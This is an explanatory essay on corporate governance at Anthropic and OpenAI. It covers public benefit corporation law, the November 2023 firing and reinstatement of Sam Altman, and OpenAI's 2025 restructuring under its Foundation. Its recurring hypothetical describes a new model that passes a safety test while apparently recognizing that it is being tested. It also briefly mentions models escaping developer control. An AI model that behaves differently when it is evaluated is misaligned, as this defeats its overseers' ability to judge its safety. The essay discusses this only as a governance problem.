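# Can an AI company's corporate governance be made to serve its safety mission?

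## Why a safety mission and a company's incentives can part ways

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build advanced AI systems and are best known for the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT. Each has a stated public mission beyond earning a return. Anthropic's charter commits it to a mission to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity", according to corporate documents found by the programmer Willison (2026). OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Both companies also depend on investors who want a profit. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, and raised another $26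 billion in a private sale alongside the offering.

Corporate governance determines who makes a company's decisions, who can replace them and whose interests they must serve. Anthropic and OpenAI both set up unusual governance structures because their founders doubted that ordinary profit-seeking would keep AI safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained this doubt to TIME in 2024 in terms of externalities, the harms a business causes to people outside it. If an AI model escapes its developer's control or helps somebody build a weapon, most of the victims will own no shares in the developer, which still receives the revenue from releasing the model.

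Safety and profit often align, since customers like products that work reliably. Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, reported that Anthropic told prospective investors it expects the market to reward safe systems, although the same prospectus describes the returns on safety spending as unclear. When safety is profitable, a company's conduct reveals little about its governance, because a company that cared only about money would do the same. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly".

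A company's governance is aligned with its mission if the people with the power to decide will choose safety when it costs money, and if their decision then holds. A board that votes for caution may be replaced within a month, or may lose the staff it needs to carry out the decision.

### Who decides in an ordinary company

Anthropic and OpenAI, like most large American companies, are incorporated in Delaware. The Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter puts a corporation's business under the direction of a board. Stockholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any of them, with or without a reason. The board appoints the chief executive, who runs the company day to day. Directors may rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them, so a board considering a safety test will usually be working from management's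 account of it.

A company's charter can give one class of shares the right to elect certain directors, and then only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. Anthropic has used this freedom to let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees without a financial stake, elect most of its board.

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for those they serve, no matter who elects them. In an ordinary company, they serve the corporation and its stockholders. Under the Delaware courts' standard, as described in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026), directors must seek to maximize the company's long-term value for stockholders and may consider everyone else "only instrumentally" to that end. A director can therefore fund safety testing on the ground that a disaster would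 ruin the company, but can't give up stockholders' money simply because strangers would be safer.

In practice, this duty leaves a board wide discretion. Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without conflicts of interest, and a director who favors caution can nearly always describe it as protecting long-term value. The duty constrains directors most when control of the company is up for sale, because directors of an ordinary corporation must then pursue the best price reasonably available. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached the directors' duties, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate.

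### Three legal forms

An AI company with a mission can organize itself in one of three main ways, or combine them.

| Form | Who chooses the directors | Whom the directors owe duties to | Who may share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | Stockholders | The corporation and its stockholders | Stockholders |
| Nonprofit | Its members, or whoever its charter names, which can be the sitting directors | The charity's purposes | Nobody |
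| Public benefit corporation (PBC) | Stockholders | The corporation and its stockholders, with an obligation to balance returns against other interests | Stockholders |

A nonprofit seems well suited to a mission because nobody in it has a claim on the profits. But it has no shares to sell, and building advanced AI costs far more than donors have been willing to give. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and then created for-profit subsidiaries so that it could sell equity to investors, as the Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) recounts. A charity, the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the directors of the business.

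The public benefit corporation (PBC) is an attempt to keep investors while changing the board's duty. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC is a for-profit company that names a specific public benefit in its charter. Its board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and Weil's *Delaware public benefit corporations* counts nearly two dozen PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be soon. Anthropic has been a PBC from its early days. OpenAI Group, the business under the OpenAI Foundation, became one in October 2025.

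A Delaware court issued the first written decision on the balancing duty on 29 July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, a lender short of cash. A committee of MPower's independent directors had approved a rescue by two existing lenders, whose combined stake in the company would rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the directors had failed in their duty to get the best price. The court dismissed the claims, holding that directors of a PBC have no duty to pursue the highest price to the exclusion of the other interests they must balance. On that reading, a PBC board in Twitter's position could consider who the buyer was as well as the price he offered.

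### A three-month delay

Suppose, for example, that a company has finished a new model and expects it to sell well. One safety test was inconclusive because the model behaved properly but showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested. (Such results are realistic. Anthropic's prospectus calls possible awareness of evaluations "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety".) The safety staff ask for three months to build a better test. Waiting would cost revenue and disrupt a funding round in which investors agreed to a price assuming the model would ship.

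Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter, according to Bloomberg figures cited in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If delaying a new model wiped out one quarter's growth of that size, Anthropic would lose about $5 billion in revenue, though its older models would continue to sell. It would still have to pay for computing. Under a single agreement, with SpaceXAI, it expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month, or more than $9 billion a quarter, once all the capacity is in place, according to a passage of the prospectus quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Slower growth could strain the company's cash because customers pay by use while many infrastructure costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes from the same filing.

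None of this would make Anthropic fail, since it held over $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Commentators disagree on whether it is losing money. The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) calls it unprofitable, while thezvi counts it as profitable because most of its reported loss came from accounting charges that grew with the company's valuation. A younger company halfway through a funding round would be much less able to wait.

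The chief executive has a large financial interest in the release. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Amodei, holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost each of them over $1 billion on paper. A chief executive would also be held responsible for a disaster, which is a reason to wait. But the mission itself can also be a reason to release. Amodei has written that declining to build the technology deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, and someone who believes that can sincerely think that falling behind competitors would harm safety. At the listing, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that systems are safe, but this is a statement of intent, and he would be the one deciding whether to follow it.

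Delaying a model for safety lowers an investor's return and may worsen the price in a funding round. Releasing a dangerous model could also be ruinous, but an investor can lose no more than the value of the stake, while the harm to everyone else has no such limit, so the risk looks better to the investor than to the public. Investors can also respond before any dispute arises. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that public benefit corporation status could lead some of them to discount the stock, which would make every later share sale raise less. Companies therefore have reason to reassure investors, and thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as playing down its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

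An employee with shares has reasons to care about both the safety mission and the share price. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion in equity, an average of about $44 million each, though the holdings are surely very uneven. Staff other than the founders could sell at most 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, so most of that wealth still moved with the share price. Yet many of them joined because of the safety mission, as Kreps pointed out to NPR, and some will understand the doubtful test better than anyone on the board. An employee might argue for the delay at work and still dread its effect on the family's savings.

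The mission-minded director in this example owns no shares, so the delay costs them nothing and serves the purpose for which they took the seat. But if the three months turn up no fault in the model, the lost revenue will be plain, and the director will be unable to point to a harm that the delay prevented. Their doubt will have cost other people billions of dollars, and the people who control the seat may prefer someone else next time.

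Suppose the board votes to wait anyway. The chief executive can reopen the question every week or threaten to resign. Investors can pull out of the funding round or, if they have the votes, change the board. Employees can leave for a rival. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, described a very similar dispute to NPR, over whether to hold a model back "for a couple of months to do extra tests". He thought Anthropic's founders and employees might ally against the trustees and neutralize their control rights.

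### Permission and compulsion

A company's structure can fully permit directors to put safety first but hardly require them to, a distinction people often miss. The public benefit corporation (PBC) is the clearest example.

Although the Delaware statute uses the word "shall", its next paragraph leaves directors wide discretion. They owe no duty to any member of the public on account of the named benefit, and they are treated as having satisfied their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". In the example, a board that read the test results, heard the safety staff and waited three months would be safe from liability. It would very probably also be safe if it shipped the next morning instead, since sensible people could disagree about an inconclusive test. Brian Israel,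 then Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that the form gives a board "a flexibility, not a mandate".

The MPower ruling supports his description. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, 2026) concludes that a disinterested and informed board with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". But the stockholders complained about money and did not challenge how the directors had balanced the other interests, so it remains open how a court would treat a board accused of neglecting its public benefit. Only stockholders with a large enough holding could bring such a claim.

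Two further provisions weaken the obligation. Owning shares does not alone give a PBC director a conflict of interest over the balancing decision, so a director whose wealth depends on the release can still count as disinterested. A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, but the board chooses the objectives and the standards it is measured by.

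Some scholars doubt that the PBC form gives directors much additional freedom. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports their argument that the business judgment rule already protects an ordinary board that takes outsiders into account. This seems right for a product delay, since an ordinary board could defend a three-month delay as protection against a scandal that would wreck the company. The PBC form makes more difference when a company is for sale, and it may make some in the boardroom, where directors no longer have to present concern for the public as concern for the share price.

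The law comes closer to requiring a nonprofit's board to delay a model's release for safety, because the directors owe their duties to the charity's purposes and have no stockholders to weigh against them. But if the purpose is as broad as benefiting humanity, a director could still conclude in good faith that humanity is better off with the model released. Making a board choose delay would take a firmer constraint, such as a rule that forbids release until the model passes a specified test, and someone with the power and will to enforce it. Where the law permits caution but doesn't require it, the outcome depends on who sits on the board and who can remove them.

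People disagree about whether a company's structure can protect its safety mission from commercial pressure. Amodei and others at Anthropic think a well-designed one can, and he credits Anthropic's "checks and balances" with making a crisis like the one at OpenAI in 2023 much less likely. The Harvard Law Review chapter argues that economic pressure will defeat the design. It predicts amoral drift, a gradual movement toward ordinary profit-seeking, driven largely by employees and suppliers with big claims on future profits. Other critics worry that the people a company makes responsible for protecting its mission, whom investors do not choose, could do harm themselves if they answer to nobody. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted as OpenAI directors to dismiss its chief executive, argued in The Economist in 2024 that self-regulation will prove unenforceable without external oversight,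 "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives".

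## The firing and return of OpenAI's chief executive in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Within five days he was reinstated, and most of the directors who had removed him had left the board. People on every side of the debate about AI companies' governance cite this episode, partly because the law gave OpenAI's board unusual freedom to ignore investors.

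### The 2019 structure

OpenAI had been a nonprofit since 2015, but in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, to pay for billions of dollars' worth of computing. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return no more than $1 billion. Returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

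The nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI LP through a small company that the nonprofit owned (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024, *Board Control of a Charity’s Subsidiaries*). This company ran the partnership as its general partner, while investors and employees were limited partners with a claim on profits. It also managed a further subsidiary, in which Microsoft held a 49% stake. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board, and the directors didn't need Microsoft's consent to dismiss the chief executive (Confino, 2023, *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*).

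All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". The operating agreement for the subsidiary Microsoft invested in warned that the company might never make a profit and advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at one time, and only those without a stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

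This arrangement gave investors much less formal power than stockholders have in a public benefit corporation (PBC). Tasha McCauley, who joined the board in 2018, later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra's coverage of the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

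### From 17 to 22 November

The board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever sided with the three outsiders against Altman, giving them four of the six votes, the minimum for a majority.

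OpenAI (2023) said on Friday 17 November that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. The announcement gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but said he would keep his job. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) noted reports that three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

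By Saturday, investors were pushing for Altman's return, according to a CNBC report that the advocacy group Public Citizen cited in a letter to California's attorney general. To prepare for a split, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers draw up the paperwork for a new company that could employ OpenAI's departing staff, according to documents shown at the 2026 trial and described in California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*.

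Murati turned out to be advocating for Altman's return. On Sunday, the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI department, and one of its executives said that other OpenAI employees could join at the same pay.

About 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated Altman. A Wired report cited by Aprill and colleagues put the share at 95%. Sutskever, whose vote had made the firing possible, also signed the letter. Shear, the board's new chief executive, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

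Late on 21 November, Pacific time, the two sides reached a deal. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up their seats, while D'Angelo kept his. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce chief executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer at board meetings but didn't get to choose the directors. According to Elizabeth Lopatto's coverage of the trial for The Verge, Nadella testified that Microsoft had suggested 14 names and that only one of them, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, later became a director. She joined in March 2024, when Altman also regained his seat.

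### How people without a vote put pressure on the board

OpenAI's employees could not remove a director, but the company was worth little without them. They also had money at stake. Because OpenAI was private, they could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and relied on occasional tender offers, in which investors buy employees' equity at a set price. The board fired Altman while a tender offer was open, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026).

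Press reports at the time said that the sale valued OpenAI as a whole at about $86 billion and that the firing had put the sale in jeopardy. An employee expecting to sell $2 million of equity might have had no buyer. Aprill and colleagues argue that the letter would have carried more weight if its signatories had not stood to profit from this valuation.

The timing shows that employees had a financial motive, but not how many acted on it. They could also see that the company might collapse. Murati testified that OpenAI faced a "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that competitors, including Google's DeepMind and Musk's companies, were aggressively recruiting its staff, according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. That risk could have led employees to sign whether they cared only about the mission or only about the tender offer.

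Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign much more believable. Without it, many of the seven hundred would probably have changed their minds, and the rest would probably have scattered to different employers. Microsoft offered to let them keep working together under Altman, at the same pay and with enormous computing resources. It also held licenses to OpenAI's technology, so they might have been able to continue much of their work.

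Nadella testified that he didn't want OpenAI's people to start a separate company or "get picked off by these recruiters". He had feared employees would leave "en masse", which he said would have been bad for OpenAI and "obviously bad for Microsoft", according to The American Bazaar. *OpenAI trial Murati questions Altman's candor as Zilis describes Musk's Tesla push* summarizes Murati's testimony that staff, not Microsoft, organized the letter. Microsoft may therefore have strengthened the staff revolt without starting it.

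Other investors had leverage because OpenAI would need more of their money. They had agreed that the mission came before their returns, but that agreement did not oblige them to fund the next round or buy employees' equity. Their threat to withhold money gave staff another reason to want Altman restored.

The directors also depended on managers. Four people, three of them outsiders, could not run a company of 770 themselves, and neither of the chief executives they appointed would defend the firing. They could legally have refused to give in, but they might then have controlled a nearly empty company while its former staff built the same technology at Microsoft, where OpenAI's charter would not apply. A director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have thought that outcome worse than Altman's return.

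### Why the directors fired him

In December 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published only a summary of their findings. According to that summary, the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust between the previous board and Altman, and "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

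According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons, and that the board had acted within its broad discretion. But it also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. The new board, which had commissioned the investigation, then expressed full confidence in him. Without the full report, outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence or separated worries about safety from worries about trust.

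Toner had described the decision in similar terms soon afterward. In a post on X quoted by Aprill and colleagues, she said it was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" and denied that the board had fired Altman to slow OpenAI down. But The New York Times reported that some directors wanted to balance growth with safety and thought Altman was too focused on expansion. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a paper she co-wrote, which said that ChatGPT's release had pushed competitors to speed up or get around their own safety reviews.

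More detail about the firing emerged in spring 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. He had accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable mission, and the trial ended with the judge dismissing his claims (KTVU, *Live updates*). Toner testified by video that there had been "no one single cause" but a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She also cited complaints from two of his senior managers and what she called "his manipulation of board processes" (quoted in Slashdot, *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*).

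Toner gave ChatGPT's launch as an example of how little the board knew. She said she learned of it from screenshots on Twitter, as Robertson and Lopatto reported from the courtroom for The Verge. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, and she concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role".

McCauley gave similar testimony, citing resistance to oversight, lies and the worries of senior staff. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She connected this to safety more directly than Toner had, saying that the board was losing confidence in its oversight of the business just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher".

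Two senior insiders supported parts of this account. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a memo to the board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that she also testified that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "no". If she is right, at least one dispute about Altman's honesty also concerned safety procedure. But her account doesn't establish that this incident led the four directors to vote as they did.

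Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Musk runs a competing AI company and wanted Altman removed, so his lawyers had a strong motive to bring out damaging evidence. But the former directors and executives testified under oath about events they had taken part in, and their accounts largely agree with one another and with the statement of 17 November.

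David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified as Musk's paid expert. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely said that none was required. Schizer replied that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. His answer concerns a board's duty and doesn't prove the allegations, but it explains why trust and safety are harder to separate than WilmerHale's summary suggests, because directors need to be able to believe the chief executive to know whether a model has passed its tests.

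### What the episode is evidence for

Many people conclude that OpenAI's board had the legal power to fire Altman but could not make its decision last. No investor could vote the directors out, and the staff had all signed agreements putting the charter first, but employees still revolted. Aprill and colleagues thought that Altman's influence inside OpenAI and across the technology industry had left him "in charge and not the board". The revolt also fits the Harvard Law Review chapter's prediction that employees would help cause amoral drift.

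Another view is that the directors had enough power and used it badly. They told key stakeholders nothing beforehand, and WilmerHale found that they had not expected the firing to destabilize the company. They appointed an interim chief executive, Murati, who wanted Altman back. They could not give Shear, whom they had also chosen, an explanation that satisfied him. Nadella testified that he never got a clear explanation either, and called the board's handling "amateur city". Murati, despite her own complaints about Altman, said the way the directors handled the firing had "caused complete and utter chaos". Some critics go further and say that a board answerable to nobody nearly destroyed the organization it was supposed to protect.

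The directors had reasons for secrecy. Advance notice would have given Altman time to organize, which he later did very effectively. McCauley testified that after the vote the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". A pattern of behavior is also harder to explain in a press release than a single bad act, and giving examples might have exposed the executives who had complained.

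The behavior of Sutskever and Murati suggests that a better explanation might not have been enough to save the board's decision. Both already believed its central complaint, that Altman had deceived people, yet both came to support his return. Sutskever said he changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed. The directors might have prevented that threat if they had also secured a successor's support and won over Microsoft and a few senior researchers in advance. A single episode can't settle how much difference this would have made, but the board's weak position and its poor preparation probably both contributed to the reversal.

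It's also possible that we can learn little about safety governance from the episode. The directors were not holding back a dangerous model, and according to both WilmerHale and Toner, they were not trying to slow the company down. So the events of November 2023 did not test whether a board will choose safety when it costs money, or whether employees would accept that choice.

If the board had fired the chief executive over a failed safety test, it would still have faced pressure, because employees would still have had equity to sell and Microsoft would still have had jobs to offer. But the board might have had more allies. Many people had joined OpenAI because of its mission, and a specific danger would have been easier to explain to them than a loss of trust. Firing a popular chief executive is also far more disruptive than delaying a product for three months. Employees would have less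 reason to revolt over a delay, although the board would still need the chief executive to carry it out and to report the test results honestly.

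## OpenAI's design: a charity that controls the company

The directors who fired Altman in 2023 ran the charity that still controls OpenAI. In December 2024, the company's leaders proposed to end that control, but they dropped the proposal five months later. In October 2025, they agreed on new terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business under it became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (PBC).

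### Why put a charity in charge

OpenAI argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming whether or not a charity takes part, and that if only ordinary companies build it, a few people with no duty to the public will control it. An organization that wants to prevent this has to be one of the leading developers because, according to OpenAI's charter, "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". Being a leading developer costs far more than donors will give. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which its lawyers sent to California's attorney general, says that GPT-3 took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier.

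OpenAI takes investors' money without letting them choose its directors. In most PBCs, stockholders elect the board, so directors who keep putting safety ahead of revenue may lose their seats. At OpenAI, a charity appoints the directors, and the charity's own board owes its duties to the mission. Altman told Congress in 2023 that the charity's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

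The arrangement also gives public officials a role, because under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". If a PBC is not controlled by a charity, only its stockholders can sue over how the board balances profit against the public benefit.

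Finally, the charity owns part of the business, so commercial success pays for its other work. In October 2025, OpenAI claimed that this combination gave it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

### The plan to end the charity's control

Less than a year earlier, in December 2024, OpenAI had instead proposed that a new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The charity would own shares in the PBC and spend its money on areas such as health care, education and science.

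Investors were the main reason. OpenAI's lawyers later wrote that many potential investors had turned down recent funding rounds because of the company's unusual structure, and that those who did invest had required it to change soon. In a court filing, OpenAI said some investors could demand their money back with interest if it failed to simplify its capital structure. None of these investors could vote on who sat on the charity's board, but they came close to removing the charity from power because OpenAI needed their money.

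On 17 April 2025, opponents of the plan wrote to both attorneys general asking them to stop it. Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that more than 30 people signed the letter, including nine former OpenAI employees. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and the economists Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart, all Nobel laureates, also signed.

Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) argued that OpenAI's charitable purpose is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI is only one way of doing so. It argued that no sale price could make up for losing control of a leading developer, because the charity could not buy as much influence over AGI elsewhere. The letter compared the plan to a nuclear safety charity giving up control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes.

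The comparison is good if the charity's control works in practice, but the events of 2023 suggest that its directors could not always make their decisions last. The weaker the charity's control is, the less it loses by selling that control.

The signatories also questioned whether investors needed the charity to give up control. OpenAI had explained that investors found the caps on their profits unfamiliar, but it could remove the caps and leave the charity in charge. OpenAI's argument about competition seemed circular to them. Keeping OpenAI ahead of its rivals helps humanity only if OpenAI would handle AGI better than they would, and the charity's control was the best reason to expect that.

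In reply to a similar petition, OpenAI's lawyers argued that a company without enough money can't protect anyone, and that if better-funded rivals overtake OpenAI, its ability to make AGI beneficial "will be compromised". So the disagreement is about whether a weaker OpenAI controlled by a charity would do more good than a stronger one without that control. That is very hard to judge from outside, and OpenAI's directors were judging it while investors held money back.

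On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by her and her California colleague, Rob Bonta. OpenAI's lawyers also credited conversations with civic leaders. Investors would still get ordinary stock without caps on their returns. OpenAI said the caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". The new plan removed the caps without ending the charity's control, which the open letter had said was possible.

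Not For Private Gain (2025) said the new plan "might be a step in the right direction" but lacked detail. The two attorneys general spent the next five months negotiating the details. California signed its agreement on 27 October, and Delaware announced the next day that it would not object to the restructuring.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compared the result with the December 2024 plan and the structure OpenAI had used since 2019. The table below summarizes the main differences.

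| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The charity's control | Full control of management | A minority stockholder's votes | Appoints directors and can remove them; approves safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | On all decisions | On none | On safety and security decisions |
| The charity's financial interest | About 2%, according to 2023 reporting, plus all profits above the caps | Shares reportedly worth about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the price rises enough |
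| Who governs AGI | The charity | The business, by default | The business, subject to the charity's powers over safety and directors |

The critics called this outcome "a substantial improvement" on the original plan, but still thought that it went against OpenAI's charitable mission.

### What the Foundation can do

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares called Class N. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), or "California memorandum", the Foundation's board alone appoints the Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds those shares. The board can also remove them.

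Other stockholders can remove directors too, although they can't choose the replacements. According to Not For Private Gain, the Group's charter requires them to win a two-thirds vote and lets them remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the restructuring closed, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation opposes a removal, about nine-tenths of the other shares would have to support it, which would be impossible without Microsoft.

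This protection weakens as OpenAI sells more shares. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, fewer than four-fifths of the other shares would be enough to remove a director. The Foundation could appoint an equally cautious replacement, but the other directors would know that stockholders had removed one of their colleagues.

OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell the company, amend its governance guidelines or give existing shares a new right to vote in director elections. These vetoes mainly protect the Foundation's position. Unlike the charity under the 2019 structure, the Foundation does not control ordinary business decisions such as which products to build or how quickly to expand.

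The vetoes protect better against stockholders than against the Foundation's own directors, who can approve any of these changes or give up the Class N shares. California's attorney general gets at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to certain major changes.

Under the California memorandum's most unusual requirement, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they decide "safety and security issues", and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This rule, which is written into the Group's charter, replaces a PBC board's usual duty to balance returns against other interests on those issues.

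In the example of the three-month delay, another PBC's board could decide that the lost revenue mattered more than an inconclusive test, but OpenAI Group's directors can't give that reason. They could still release the model, perhaps because they think it will help people or that falling behind a less careful rival would be worse. The rule limits the reasons directors can use but doesn't define what the mission requires.

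It also depends on directors recognizing a decision as a safety matter. Whether to release a model after a doubtful test clearly is one, but a sales target that leaves safety staff only two weeks for testing may look like ordinary business. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission.

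OpenAI Group must also publish the OpenAI Charter and use its principles. The charter commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any other safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. But this commitment is not in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation, so the critics think it does not legally bind the company.

### Who can stop a release

A decision to release a major model starts well below the board. OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and how it responds to them. Under the April 2025 version, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and safeguards and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides.

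The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, can overrule that decision. The California memorandum gives it "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. It can require further safeguards or halt a release even when "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", so passing the company's own tests doesn't guarantee that a model will be released.

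In the three-month example, the advisory group might recommend release because the model passed the test, and Altman might agree. The committee could still decide that the result meant little, because the model had shown signs of recognizing that it was being tested. It could refuse to approve the release until the safety staff had built a better test.

To do this, the committee would have to know about the problem. Its chair receives everything that OpenAI Group's directors receive, including any additional material on safety, but management produces much of that material. The committee's members are also part-time and oversee a company with thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain argued that without full-time staff and outside experts, the committee could become "a rubber stamp".

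Outsiders don't know all of the committee's powers, because the September 2024 board document defining them is not public. The California memorandum requires OpenAI to give the attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The memorandum does not give members fixed terms, so it would not by itself stop the Foundation's board from replacing a member for objecting too often.

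Neither OpenAI's account of its structure nor the California memorandum mentions a release that the committee has halted. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the charity's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), saying there was "no evidence of the nonprofit ever imposing its values on the for-profit". The 2023 firing was arguably an attempt to impose those values, but it lasted only five days.

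The committee may be active despite the lack of a public example. The California memorandum doesn't require it to publish its decisions, so it may have demanded changes privately. Management may also drop a plan because it expects the committee to object. But outsiders can't tell a committee with this kind of influence from one that agrees to everything. Even OpenAI's pauses in 2026 would show the committee's strength only if the committee had imposed them on managers who wanted to continue.

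### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation's directors are meant to be guardians, people who have power over a company and a duty to protect its mission, and whom investors did not choose. But most of them also sit on the company board they are supposed to supervise.

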